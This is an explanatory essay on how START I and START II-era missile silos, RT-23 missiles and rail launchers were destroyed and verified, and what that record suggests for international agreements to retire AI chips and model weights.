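# Verified destruction of silos, missiles and warheads in the START II era, and whether AI chips and models could be retired the same way

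## What was START II, and why compare it with AI hardware?

START II was a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, signed by Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin in Moscow on 3 January 1993. It would have limited each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads on long-range missiles and bombers ready for use, and abolished land-based missiles that carry more than one warhead, but it never entered into force. During the 1990s and 2000s, the United States, Russia and Ukraine still destroyed many missiles and missile silos under an earlier treaty, START I, and related agreements, following agreed procedures and observing each other's work. The United States paid for much of the work in the former Soviet Union.

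Researchers who study international AI agreements are interested in this record. A future agreement might require states to give up some of the specialised chips that AI depends on, or to stop using a trained model, and each state would want proof that the others had done so.

### Missiles, silos and warheads

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) divides an ICBM into a rocket, a guidance system and a payload of one or more reentry vehicles, each armed with a thermonuclear warhead. The main rocket burns for three to five minutes. A smaller rocket then sets each reentry vehicle on its path, and the warheads explode over their targets about half an hour after launch. Technicians can take a warhead off a missile, store it and mount it again, so a country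 can destroy a missile and still keep its payload.

A silo, or "silo launcher" in the treaties, is an underground concrete shaft for launching an ICBM. Its walls protect the missile from all but very close explosions. According to Bunn and Tsipis, a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American silo to destroy the missile inside.

In the late 1960s the United States began testing missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let each warhead strike a different target. One missile could therefore attack several silos. Bunn and Tsipis use the example of the SS-18, the largest Soviet ICBM, which carried ten warheads. They calculate that one warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo if everything worked. Two warheads had an 86 per cent chance, or 72 per cent if a quarter of the missiles failed.

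If both sides have only single-warhead missiles, an attacker who aims two at every silo uses two missiles to destroy an average of 0.72, and ends up worse off than the victim. If every missile carries ten warheads, one missile can target five silos and destroy an average of 3.6 missiles, along with their 36 warheads. Firing first then brings a large advantage, and a side that waits may lose most of its silo-based force, so both sides have a reason to launch early in a crisis. George H. W. Bush had this in mind when he called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons" in 1992.

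Bunn and Tsipis thought the danger was exaggerated, because an attacker could not know how well thousands of untried weapons would perform together. An error in the estimated position of one silo would probably recur across the whole missile field, and the first explosions could wreck warheads arriving later. They judged that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American silos.

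Pavel Podvig's *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) goes further and disputes the motive. In his account, the Soviet leadership decided in 1969 to plan for retaliation after absorbing an attack. Few missiles would survive, so each had to carry as many warheads as possible. A state that already expects to lose most of its missiles feels little pressure to "use them or lose them". Podvig's history helps correct American assumptions about Soviet intentions, but it doesn't change the exchange ratios that American negotiators worked from.

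### What the treaty would have required

START II set its limits in two phases, with the second due by 1 January 2003. Article I, as printed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II Treaty*, limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads by that date, with at most 1,750 on submarine missiles and none on ICBMs of multiple-warhead types. The deadline would have moved forward to the end of 2000 if the two governments had agreed on a programme of assistance for the reductions within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so the negotiators evidently expected the pace to depend on funding.

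The heaviest obligations fell on Russia's land-based force. The Soviet Union had built 308 silos for the SS-18, and START I already required the destruction of 154 of them. START II would have let Russia refit up to 90 of the other 154 for a smaller, single-warhead missile, and required it to destroy the remaining 64 along with every SS-18 missile. Russia would also have had to destroy or convert the launchers of the RT-23 (NATO's SS-24), a ten-warhead ICBM based in silos and on trains. It could have kept 105 of its 170 six-warhead SS-19s if it reduced each to one warhead. The United States would have given up the ten-warhead Peacekeeper and left one warhead on each Minuteman III. It would have kept its missile submarines, with about half their warheads.

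START II took nearly all its verification rules from START I, whose provisions applied under Article V unless the new treaty said otherwise. The few exceptions would have given inspectors extra visits to watch the destruction of SS-18s and the refitting of their silos, and let them see how many nuclear weapons each type of heavy bomber could carry. In the letter that sent the treaty to Congress, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), Bush justified these arrangements only by reference to START I. He wrote that he was convinced the parties could verify that treaty and so was "equally confident" about START II.

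### Why START II never took effect

START II could enter into force only after the United States and Russia had both ratified it and then exchanged the ratification documents. The US Senate approved the treaty on 26 January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, took four years longer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* (2003), the Duma postponed one scheduled vote in December 1998 in response to American and British air strikes on Iraq, and another in April 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

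Russian politicians also had older reasons to dislike the agreement. Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on multiple-warhead ICBMs than the United States did. It would have had to scrap those missiles and then build many expensive single-warhead ones to keep parity with the United States (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). Partly to ease this burden, the two governments signed a protocol in September 1997 that moved the final deadline from January 2003 to the end of 2007, but the protocol also had to be ratified.

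By then START II had become linked to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. American plans for such defences worried Moscow, and the Duma saw START II as a way to put pressure on the United States. It approved the treaty on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, with conditions that Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian Ratification of START II* (2000) prints in full. Article 9 of the Russian law delayed the exchange of ratification documents until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and several agreements connected with the ABM Treaty. Article 2 allowed Russia to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

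The Senate never voted on the 1997 package. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, the Russian Foreign Ministry issued a statement, included in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), complaining that the United States had "refused to ratify" START II. The Senate had in fact approved the original treaty, though not the later additions. Citing the American actions, the ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the duty under international law to avoid defeating the purpose of a treaty it had signed while ratification was pending.

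Boese called the announcement more symbolic than substantive, since there was no treaty in force to leave. But it left Russia free to extend the service life of the SS-18s that START II would have abolished, and Russia kept some of them. The replacement treaty, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which the two presidents had signed three weeks before the announcement, set a lower ceiling on warheads but did not ban multiple-warhead ICBMs.

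### What was destroyed, and under which agreements

The legal obligation to destroy the silos and missiles of this period came from START I. Popular accounts often describe them as destroyed "under START II", an easy mistake because the dates overlap and START II would have used START I's procedures for most of the same work.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Five months later the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* describes fears at the time that one nuclear power would become four and that the weapons might be stolen or sold. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, all four countries joined START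 I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also agreed to become states without nuclear weapons.

START I entered into force on 5 December 1994. The parties completed its reductions by December 2001, and it expired on 5 December 2009. START II would have reused its verification methods. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with their locations, and renewed the whole list every six months. Each could monitor the other with satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means, and neither was allowed to interfere with the other's. Both sides also carried out on-site inspections. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* counts 335 American and 243 Russian inspections in the treaty's first seven years.

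Ukraine's case shows most clearly why the label "START II" is wrong. Only the United States and Russia signed that treaty, so it could not have governed silos or missiles in Ukraine even if it had entered into force. The work there was done under START I, the Lisbon Protocol and assistance agreements with the United States. The money came largely from the US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called the Nunn-Lugar programme after the two senators who sponsored it.

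START I "did not require destruction of a single nuclear warhead", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *20th Anniversary of START*. The Arms Control Association confirms that START II would have followed the same rule. Both treaties attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted the missiles. When a country destroyed a missile and its launcher, the attributed warheads no longer counted, whatever had happened to the real ones. Thousands went to Russia for dismantlement under other arrangements. In 1997 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed that a third treaty, START III, should take up the destruction of warheads, but negotiations were to wait until START II entered into force, and they never began.

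### Chips, data centres and model weights

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training computes these weights by running an enormous quantity of data through the network and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to answer a question or carry out a task without changing them. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights make a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

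Both kinds of work rely on AI chips, processors built for this sort of arithmetic. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them and house them in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let many chips work on one task. Because chip designs differ in speed, analysts measure their combined computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for AI.

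*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a treaty could use these quantities, and includes a full draft text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a little below what several well-known models of 2025 had used. It also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the prohibited total, running nonstop at full speed, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use to a state trying to train a prohibited model quickly.

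The draft focuses on chips because they are expensive, specialised and made by only a few companies, whereas ideas and software leave few physical traces. But chips are harder to categorise than missile silos. An SS-18 silo had no other plausible use, while Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft therefore sets its limit by total computing power.

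Destroying the chips that trained a model leaves its weights intact. The weights are a file that can run on other chips, and deleting one copy leaves any others in place. A warhead also outlasts the missile that carried it, but it can't be quickly duplicated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that earlier writers on computing power had the same reservation, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware alone.

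### Declared objects and hidden ones

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed argument for the comparison. Inspectors in both fields would have to check national inventories of equipment, some of it with ordinary civilian uses, against well-resourced opponents and without exposing the owner's secrets. Baker concludes that substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties for AI to levels that governments managed in the nuclear case. His conclusion concerns rules on how states use their chips for training. An inspector confirming that a chip no longer exists has less to check, because there is no need to learn what the chip was computing.

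*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation, which makes smuggling harder to detect. This is a common objection to the comparison, but it applies more to uranium than to START I, whose inspectors mainly counted and measured manufactured objects and could check missiles by serial number. The inspectors' great advantage was that missile fields are large enough for satellites to photograph, whereas a chip fits in the palm of a hand.

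Whether the START methods could work for AI depends on whether an inspector can confirm the destruction of a particular silo, missile or chip that its owner has declared, and whether anyone can know that the owner has no others. Inspectors may be able to do the first without being able to do the second. Baker's clearest evidence of this comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not make them. Its earlier inspection system concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon during inspections.

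Governments then gave the agency wider rights to visit undeclared places, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. That is encouraging, but there were few known attempts to cheat, and some violations may have gone undiscovered. Baker also explains why a declaration is useful even from a government that may lie. If Russia reports only a national total of missiles, another state must know about many bases to prove the figure false, but if Russia reports the number at each base, one inspection can be enough. A register of the chips at each data centre would let inspectors catch a false entry in the same way, but only at the sites listed.

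## How did each side know that a silo had been destroyed?

Under START I, a country destroying a silo announced the work, broke up the top of the shaft by an agreed method and left the hole open, and the other side checked the result with satellites. Neither side had the right to send inspectors to watch the destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* gives the full text of the rules, and an American legal analysis, *START I*, explains what several of them were for.

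### The procedure, step by step

The owner gave 30 days' notice before starting to destroy a silo, then moved all missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away from it. According to the legal analysis, clearing the area reduced uncertainty for the side watching by satellite. If a missile container lay beside an open shaft, an analyst could not easily tell from a photograph whether the crew was emptying the silo or loading it.

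Elimination officially began when the owner opened, removed or destroyed the silo door. The owner sent a second notice and had 180 days to finish. It had to get rid of the door and destroy the upper part of the silo and the headworks, the reinforced structure around the mouth of the shaft. It could dig at least eight metres deep or blast at least six. The protocol doesn't explain why the depths differ, but explosives probably crack some of the concrete below the crater, which an excavator would leave sound.

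A silo counted as holding a deployed missile until its owner had dug or blasted it to the required depth, so a country got no credit for removing the missile, opening the silo door or doing only part of the work. Once the work was done, the silo dropped out of the country's total and the country notified the other side.

The hole then had to stay visible for another 90 days. During the work, the owner could fill the shaft up to the bottom of the crater and smooth the slopes for safety, but it could not fill the crater until the 90 days were over. Satellites pass over a given place only at certain times, and clouds can block their view, so three months gave the other side many chances to get a clear picture.

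### Why satellites were enough

The legal analysis justifies the lack of inspections by saying that satellites could monitor the work. This was reasonable for silos. A silo can't move, and each side had given the other a list of locations, so analysts knew where to look and had years of earlier photographs for comparison. They also had little reason to fear a fake, because they had watched the same missile fields in service. But the START II analysis sent to the U.S. Senate explains that inspectors had to watch the destruction of SS-18 missiles, because satellites could not confirm that the objects in the cutting yard were real missiles.

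The crater removed only the upper part of the silo. Minuteman shafts in North Dakota were about 27 metres deep, and the contractors there left the lower 21 metres in the ground. But the owner had lost the door and the reinforced top that protected the missile. To reuse the shaft, it would have had to clear the rubble, cast new walls, fit another door weighing about 100 tonnes and reinstall the launch equipment. The other side was already observing the site, and its satellites would have passed over many times before the silo was ready.

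Analysts without access to military satellites can now follow some of this activity. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Breaking Defense (2025) that images of one American silo showed unusual activity from mid-August, probably including vehicles. He thought it very likely that the Air Force was decommissioning the site, but it was unclear exactly what the crews were doing, whereas a six-metre crater is much easier to interpret.

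Satellite images of a crater could confirm only that a launcher had been destroyed. START I did not require a country to destroy a missile for every silo it gave up, and according to the legal analysis, the owner could keep the missile in storage.

### Pervomaisk, 1996 to 2002

Pervomaisk, about 240 kilometres south of Kyiv, was one of two Ukrainian missile bases and had both SS-19 and RT-23 silos. On 5 January 1996 the defence ministers of the United States, Ukraine and Russia, William Perry, Valeriy Shmarov and Pavel Grachev, turned three keys in a detonator and blew up an SS-19 silo. Kozaryn (1996), in *Reaping Wheat, Not War in Central Ukraine*, reports that the Ukrainians had removed the missile's six warheads in March 1994 and the missile itself a year later.

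The event was partly a show. According to a Ukrainian account held by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, the ministers were in stands under the three countries' flags, where Grachev remarked that each silo yielded 450 tons of naval steel. A U.S. Department of War photograph, *Perry, Shmarov and Grachev plant sunflowers at a former Ukraine missile site*, shows them back near Pervomaisk on 4 June, on the former site of Silo 110. If this was the silo they had blown up in January, five months had passed, more than the 90 days the treaty required.

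Grachev attended as a guest, not to verify the destruction for Russia. He had also been a guest the previous autumn, when he and Perry blew up a Minuteman II silo in Missouri. At neither place did he have measurements to take or a report to sign under START I. The same was true of two members of the US Congress who took part in the partial demolition of another Pervomaisk silo in October 1997. Treaty inspectors were drawn from an agreed list, used agreed equipment, and wrote a factual report after each visit. Their governments then decided what the findings meant.

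Contractors were also on site, to do the demolition work. The American engineering company Bechtel managed the destruction of Ukraine's 132 SS-19 silos under the Nunn-Lugar programme, and 66 had been eliminated by November 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Congressmen Visit Missile Sites in Russia, Ukraine* (1997). Bechtel then took on the RT-23 silos at Pervomaisk, under a contract it announced at $27 million. The contract covered removing the missiles and demolishing control centres, tunnels, fuel tanks and security fences. Ukrainian subcontractors were to do most of the work and had to finish destroying the silos by December 2001, the month of START I's deadline.

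The United States was therefore paying a company that worked at the shafts, and must have known far more about them than satellites could show. But that access came from an assistance programme and was not a right under the treaty, and Russia had no comparable access to the American missile fields.

The last silo in Ukraine was destroyed on 30 October 2001. RFE/RL (2001) reported that Ukrainian and American civilians set off the charges. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ukraine Completes Denuclearisation Process* (2001) adds that Nunn-Lugar experts directed the operation and that a Ukrainian deputy defence minister and an American programme official attended. Kublanov's *Extermination of the last ICBM RS-22 launch control center*, a press photograph of that day's explosion, has a caption that identifies the target as a control centre. If this is a mistake, it is understandable, because the control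 centres at Pervomaisk were also hardened silos, according to Bechtel.

Kublanov's caption also puts the contract at $40 million, perhaps because the work had grown, and the total at 49 silos and three control centres. Bechtel's *Weapons-Destruction Program Complete, Eliminating Nuclear, Biological and Chemical Threat* lists 46 silos and four control centres. Disarmament Diplomacy also gives 46 as the number of RT-23s Ukraine inherited. Public totals like these are a poor record of what happened, but the treaty parties did not depend on them because they could compare each notification with their own photographs of a particular declared silo.

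A ceremony on 24 October 2002 marked the end of the site restoration, and the land went to the local community for farming. The historian Harahan said at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that the United States had spent $630 million between 1994 and 2004 eliminating Ukraine's missile and bomber forces and their bases.

### The Minuteman III silos in North Dakota

The United States applied the same rules to its own silos. After destroying two fields of Minuteman II silos, in South Dakota and Missouri, it turned to the 150 Minuteman III silos around Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The Air Force removed the last missile there in June 1998, and the demolition company Veit blew up the first silo on 6 October 1999.

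Construction Equipment Guide (2000) describes how workers destroyed a silo. They first salvaged the steel lining of the shaft. They then spent about two days drilling holes in the surrounding concrete, packed them with some 800 pounds (360 kilograms) of explosives, and blasted the top six metres, the minimum depth under START I. After digging out the debris with two excavators, they put rubble down the shaft and capped it with 46 centimetres of concrete at the bottom of the crater. The silo door was too tough to shatter, so they buried it three metres deep nearby.

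In DEMOLITION magazine's *‘Last Blast’ for MMIII Missile Silos* (2002), an Air Force treaty officer explains that his office notified the State Department once the contractor had a site ready. The State Department translated the notice and passed it to the other parties. The site then went into "observation status" for 90 days, after which the contractor could fill the hole, spread gravel and sow grass.

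Veit blew up 14 silos in 1999, 86 in 2000 and 49 in 2001, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. About 500 people attended the last explosion, on 24 August 2001, and several dignitaries took turns pressing buttons on the detonator panel. Neither they nor the ministers at Pervomaisk had a role in verification. The Arms Control Association's *Last Minuteman III Missile Silo Destroyed* links the timing to START I's deadline of 5 December. The planners had left room for the 90-day observation period before then, although a silo stopped counting as soon as its demolition was complete. The last silo at Pervomaisk was destroyed only five weeks before the deadline, so its observation period ran into 2002.

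Those figures add up to 149 because North Dakota's historical society preserved the 150th silo. START I allowed a country to keep a silo as an exhibit after making it unusable, and gave the other side the right to inspect items on display. The National Park Service's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991* describes a Minuteman II silo in South Dakota that was preserved under the same rule. Unlike a crater, a preserved silo might still work, and a satellite cannot see whether it does.

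The Grand Forks contract was worth about $13.8 million, or roughly $92,000 per silo, including sealing the control centres. The cost per silo was several times higher at Pervomaisk, but that contract also paid for handling missiles and liquid rocket fuel.

### START II's plan for refitting SS-18 silos

Russia planned to put the smaller SS-25 missile in the 90 SS-18 silos that START II would have let it convert, which was cheaper than building new silos. A converted silo would have kept its door, its headworks and a working shaft, so it would have looked much the same from above. The negotiators therefore wrote inspections into the procedure.

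Russia would have had to pour five metres of concrete into the bottom of each shaft, leaving too little depth for an SS-18. It would also have had to fix a ring near the top with a diameter of no more than 2.9 metres, too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through. Nobody could have removed the ring without destroying both it and its attachment to the wall.

Either change alone would have kept an SS-18 out, so a cheating crew would have had to undo both. Inspectors could have checked the ring from the top of the silo on any later visit. A new missile would have hidden the concrete, so they would have had to verify it before the missile was installed.

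To check the concrete, US inspectors would have measured the depth of the shaft before the pour and after the concrete had hardened. They would also have measured the ring. For each silo, the United States could have chosen whether its inspectors also watched the entire pour from a place with a clear view of the bottom.

Russia suggested the second method to save money, because inspectors would have spent much less time on site. According to the analysis sent to the U.S. Senate, the American side was interested if it could find equipment to confirm the integrity of the fill. A depth measurement shows only where the surface of the concrete is, so a thin slab over an empty space would give the same reading as five solid metres. Inspectors could have ruled that out by watching the pour.

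Other rules limited what Russia could put in the silo afterwards. The launch canister, the tube that holds the missile, could be no wider than 2.5 metres. That limit alone would have allowed a new single-warhead missile of a similar size, so Grachev also promised in a letter to the American defence secretary that Russia would install only missiles of the SS-25 type. The letter was politically binding but not part of the treaty. The United States would also have gained four extra inspections a year at the converted silos, where inspectors could look for the ring and confirm that the missile carried one warhead.

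According to the U.S. Senate analysis, the changes would be "extremely difficult and time-consuming to reverse". The extra inspections suggest that the negotiators wanted to keep checking anyway. START II never entered into force, so inspectors never used any of these arrangements.

### The quarrel over converted American launchers

Russia and the United States later disagreed over conversion under New START, which replaced START I in 2011 and limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the treaty's rules for conversion and elimination as "far less demanding" than those of START I.

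The lighter rules caused little trouble for silos. Air Force Times' *Last of deactivated Malmstrom missile silos eliminated* (2014) reports that contractors at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana filled the launch tubes with earth and gravel and buried the doors, which was faster and cheaper than the more destructive methods START I had required. START I had not required a visit, but in return for the lighter rules these silos went through a 60-day inspection window before they stopped counting, according to the Air Force Global Strike Command.

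Submarines were harder than silos because the United States wanted to keep all 14 of its Trident missile submarines in service. It disabled four launch tubes on each, 56 in all. Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, found that the United States disabled the last 20 in a six-month period in 2017. The Navy apparently removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. The Air Force also converted 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons.

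In February 2018 Russia announced that it could not confirm that these launchers and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. Its main objection was that the Navy could put the generators back and unbolt the covers. Russia therefore regarded a converted tube as an empty launcher, which still counted toward the limit of 800. With the 97 disputed items included, the United States would have been well above that limit.

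The U.S. State Department (2023) called the Russian claims false and said that U.S. procedures "render the converted items incapable of employing nuclear weapons". The United States held that New START required a converted launcher to be incapable of this but did not require the conversion to be permanent. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes were still disabled.

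The United States had the better case on the wording. The treaty's protocol let the owner choose among several ways to convert a submarine launcher, including removing the gas generator. But it also required that the other side be able to confirm the result. If the other side had doubts, the owner had to give a demonstration, but the protocol did not specify what should happen if the other side remained unconvinced. START I's silo rules left much less room for such a dispute, because both sides could see whether there was a hole six or eight metres deep.

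The American answer also depended on continued inspections, as would any promise to disable AI chips instead of destroying them. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START. According to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia stopped sending all notifications on February 28, including those about conversion and elimination. The State Department replied that Russian inspectors were still welcome in the United States, but none came to inspect the tubes.

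*New START's Uncertain Future*, a Deep Cuts Commission paper by American, Russian and German experts, concluded that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers by satellite with fairly high confidence. It also noted that Russia could pursue its complaint about conversions if the treaty returned to full operation. The treaty never did, and it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia can still photograph the missile fields in North Dakota, but it no longer has the right to check whether the covers on 56 converted Trident tubes are bolted down.

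## How were the RT-23 missiles destroyed?

Satellites could confirm that a silo was gone, but not what had happened to its missile. For the RT-23, the parties to START I therefore agreed that inspectors would identify each missile and watch its destruction. Russia had destroyed all 56 of its RT-23s by April 2008. Ukraine dismantled its missiles but could not dispose of all the fuel. In 2023, a Russian attack hit the plant where Ukraine stored the old rocket motors.

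### The missile and where it stood

The RT-23 had three stages, was about 23 metres long and weighed roughly 104 tonnes. It burned solid fuel, which was bonded to the inside of each stage. Crews can drain liquid fuel from a missile, but they have to burn solid fuel, blow it up or cut it out of the casing. The missile was kept in a sealed canister that protected it in transport and storage and also served as its launch tube. A design bureau in Dnipro developed the missile and a plant in nearby Pavlohrad assembled it, so after 1991 the bureau and the plant were both in Ukraine.

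When the Soviet Union ended, 46 RT-23s stood in silos at Pervomaisk. *Ukraine Special Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists another 14 undeployed missiles in Ukraine. Russia had ten in silos and 36 on trains. Each train carried three launchers, in wagons that looked like refrigerated vans or passenger carriages. Defense Daily, reporting a Pentagon announcement, gives a higher Russian total of 56, with 14 in silos and 42 on trains. The additional ten were probably spares in storage.

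### Why the silo missiles followed the rules for mobile ones

START I's inspected procedure covered the RT-23s in silos as well as those on trains, even though it applied only to "ICBMs for mobile launchers". The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* defines that category to include every missile of a type if even one of them has been on a mobile launcher or launched from one, so the RT-23s on trains brought in the whole type. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* confirms that the category included "those SS-24s deployed in silos". It also included the American Peacekeeper, although every deployed Peacekeeper was in a silo.

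The negotiators had good reason to be stricter with these types, because a spare RT-23 might have gone onto a train. A spare missile that needs a silo is of little use without one, and satellites can count silos. START I therefore limited each side to 250 missiles of mobile types outside their launchers, of which at most 125 could be for rail launchers. It set no such limit on other stored ICBMs. The owner only had to make one of those inoperable and notify the other side to eliminate it, according to *START I*, the American legal analysis of the treaty.

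### The inspected procedure

As with a silo, the owner gave 30 days' notice, but the work had to happen at a facility on an agreed list, within agreed boundaries. *Pavlograd Chemical Plant*, a GlobalSecurity reference page, describes how the parties redrew the boundary of the Pavlohrad site in 1997. Inspectors could not enter areas outside the new boundary unless another inspection site covered them. The inspecting country announced its team at least 72 hours before arrival.

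Before the inspectors came, the owner had to remove the reentry vehicles, with the warheads inside them. It could do this months earlier and somewhere else, and it could keep the warheads. The owner could also remove the guidance electronics and any decoys, separate the stages and take out the fuel. It had to destroy only the parts the protocol named and could salvage the rest, so it could have kept the guidance equipment as spares.

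The inspectors then measured the missiles and canisters to confirm their type and number. This was difficult when the missile was still inside its canister. Soviet negotiators had refused to make removal compulsory, arguing that the solid fuel was unstable and could explode outside the canister's controlled climate. They also insisted on principle that the canister was part of the missile. Under the compromise, the owner gave the other side data for recognising the type. If that was not enough, the owner could let inspectors look in through maintenance hatches or specially cut openings, and had to remove the missile if nothing else settled the question.

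Inspectors also read each missile's unique identifier, a production number. The owner applied the numbers with its own technology and gave the other side the full list. According to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, missiles that already existed when the parties signed START I in July 1991 had the number only on the canister. Later missiles had numbers on both the canister and the first stage, with a record linking the two. RT-23 production had ended by September 1991, so nearly all RT-23s must have had the number only on the canister.

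The number on a canister did not prove what was inside, so a cheating state could in principle have put a dummy in it and hidden the real missile. The measurements made this harder, and a dummy would have had no fuel to burn. If the Soviet warnings about the fuel were true, a missile hidden outside its canister would also have been dangerous to keep.

FAS explains that a canister counted as holding a missile from the time it first left the factory with one until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination, so a country could not simply claim that a canister was empty. Inspectors could also read missiles' numbers during visits to bases and storage sites, so a country that reused a destroyed missile's number on another missile risked being caught.

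Workers could then destroy the missile while the inspectors watched. They burned or blew up any stages that still contained fuel. They had to crush, flatten, explode or cut in half whatever was left of the motor casings and nozzles, the sections that joined the stages, the front section, and the small powered unit that aimed and released the warheads. They also had to make the canister unusable, which they could do by crushing it or cutting it up. The inspectors' leader and one of the host country's escorts then completed a factual report, and the missile stopped counting under the treaty.

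FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* also lists some easier ways to remove a missile from the START I count. A country could fire the missile in a flight test, and the other side would check by satellite. As with silos, it could also disable the missile and put it on display, and the other side then had 30 days to inspect it. If a country judged that it had lost a missile in an accident, it only had to send a notification, and the missile stopped counting from the date the country gave. The protocol required no inspection in that case, perhaps because there might be nothing left to inspect. A dishonest country could have invented an accident, although a series of them would have looked suspicious.

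### Cutting up the trains

A rail launcher consisted of a railcar and the mechanism that raised the missile upright. Workers removed the mechanism and cut its frame in two. They also stripped out the launch equipment and cut the railcar in half. They were not allowed to cut at assembly joints, where a crew could have bolted the pieces back together. Inspectors watched this work too.

The rules for truck launchers were less strict, because the Soviet side wanted to use the vehicles in the civilian economy. Workers had to destroy the lifting gear and cut at least 0.78 metres off the back of the chassis, but the owner could keep the truck. START I banned the owner from lengthening the chassis again. *START I* traces this ban to an episode under the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of shorter range. Inspectors had watched the Soviets complete the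 agreed procedure on launchers for the SS-23 missile, but the Soviets later partly undid it by welding sections back onto some of the vehicles.

The owner of a railcar that had been cut in half had no such opportunity. The other special wagons on each train, such as the generator and control cars, did not count as launchers, so the protocol did not require their destruction. According to Defense Daily, the American assistance programme made them inoperable anyway.

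### Russia finishes at Perm

START I governed how Russia destroyed its RT-23s but did not require it to give up the type. START II would have, but it never entered into force. Russia retired the missiles as they neared the end of their service life, and by then it depended on Ukraine to help maintain them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ukraine Missile Chronology* (2009) records that in February 2001 the director of Pivdenmash, the Ukrainian factory that had built Soviet ICBMs, said his specialists were still helping Russia maintain its RT-23s.

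He also disclosed that, while the Duma was debating START II, someone had asked the factory about restarting ICBM production. He thought this was possible in theory but would have taken considerable time and money and broken international agreements. Russia therefore could not easily have replaced the missiles it destroyed. It later worked on a new rail-based missile system, the Barguzin, but by 2017 had frozen the project for lack of money.

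American-funded work on the missiles began in September 2000. The Pentagon's threat reduction agency and the Russian space agency jointly renovated and ran plants for dismantling the missiles. They also equipped sites where crews unloaded missiles from the trains, drained liquid fuel from the warhead-release units and burned the solid-fuel motors. A plan for a burning plant at Votkinsk collapsed after environmental objections, and crews burned the motors at Perm instead. The work was slow, partly because Russia kept some of the trains on duty. The missile division at Kostroma still had 15 operational missiles in January 2005 and gave them up later that year.

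In April 2008 American and Russian officials watched workers at Perm make the final cuts to the last RT-23. Arnaudo reports in *Threat Reduction Programs Meet Benchmarks* that the Pentagon programme responsible had $91 million for that fiscal year, which also had to cover the disposal of other Russian missiles. The United States learned about the work from START I inspectors and from the staff of an assistance programme that helped to run the plants. This is about as strong as evidence of destruction gets for declared missiles, but it could not rule out an undeclared missile, which would never have come to Perm.

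### The motors at Pavlohrad

Ukraine agreed in May 1997 to destroy its RT-23s with American help and began withdrawing them from duty in July 1998. The warheads had already gone to Russia. Technicians separated the missiles into stages, and 163 motors, loaded with about 5,000 tons of fuel in total, went into storage at two plants in Pavlohrad.

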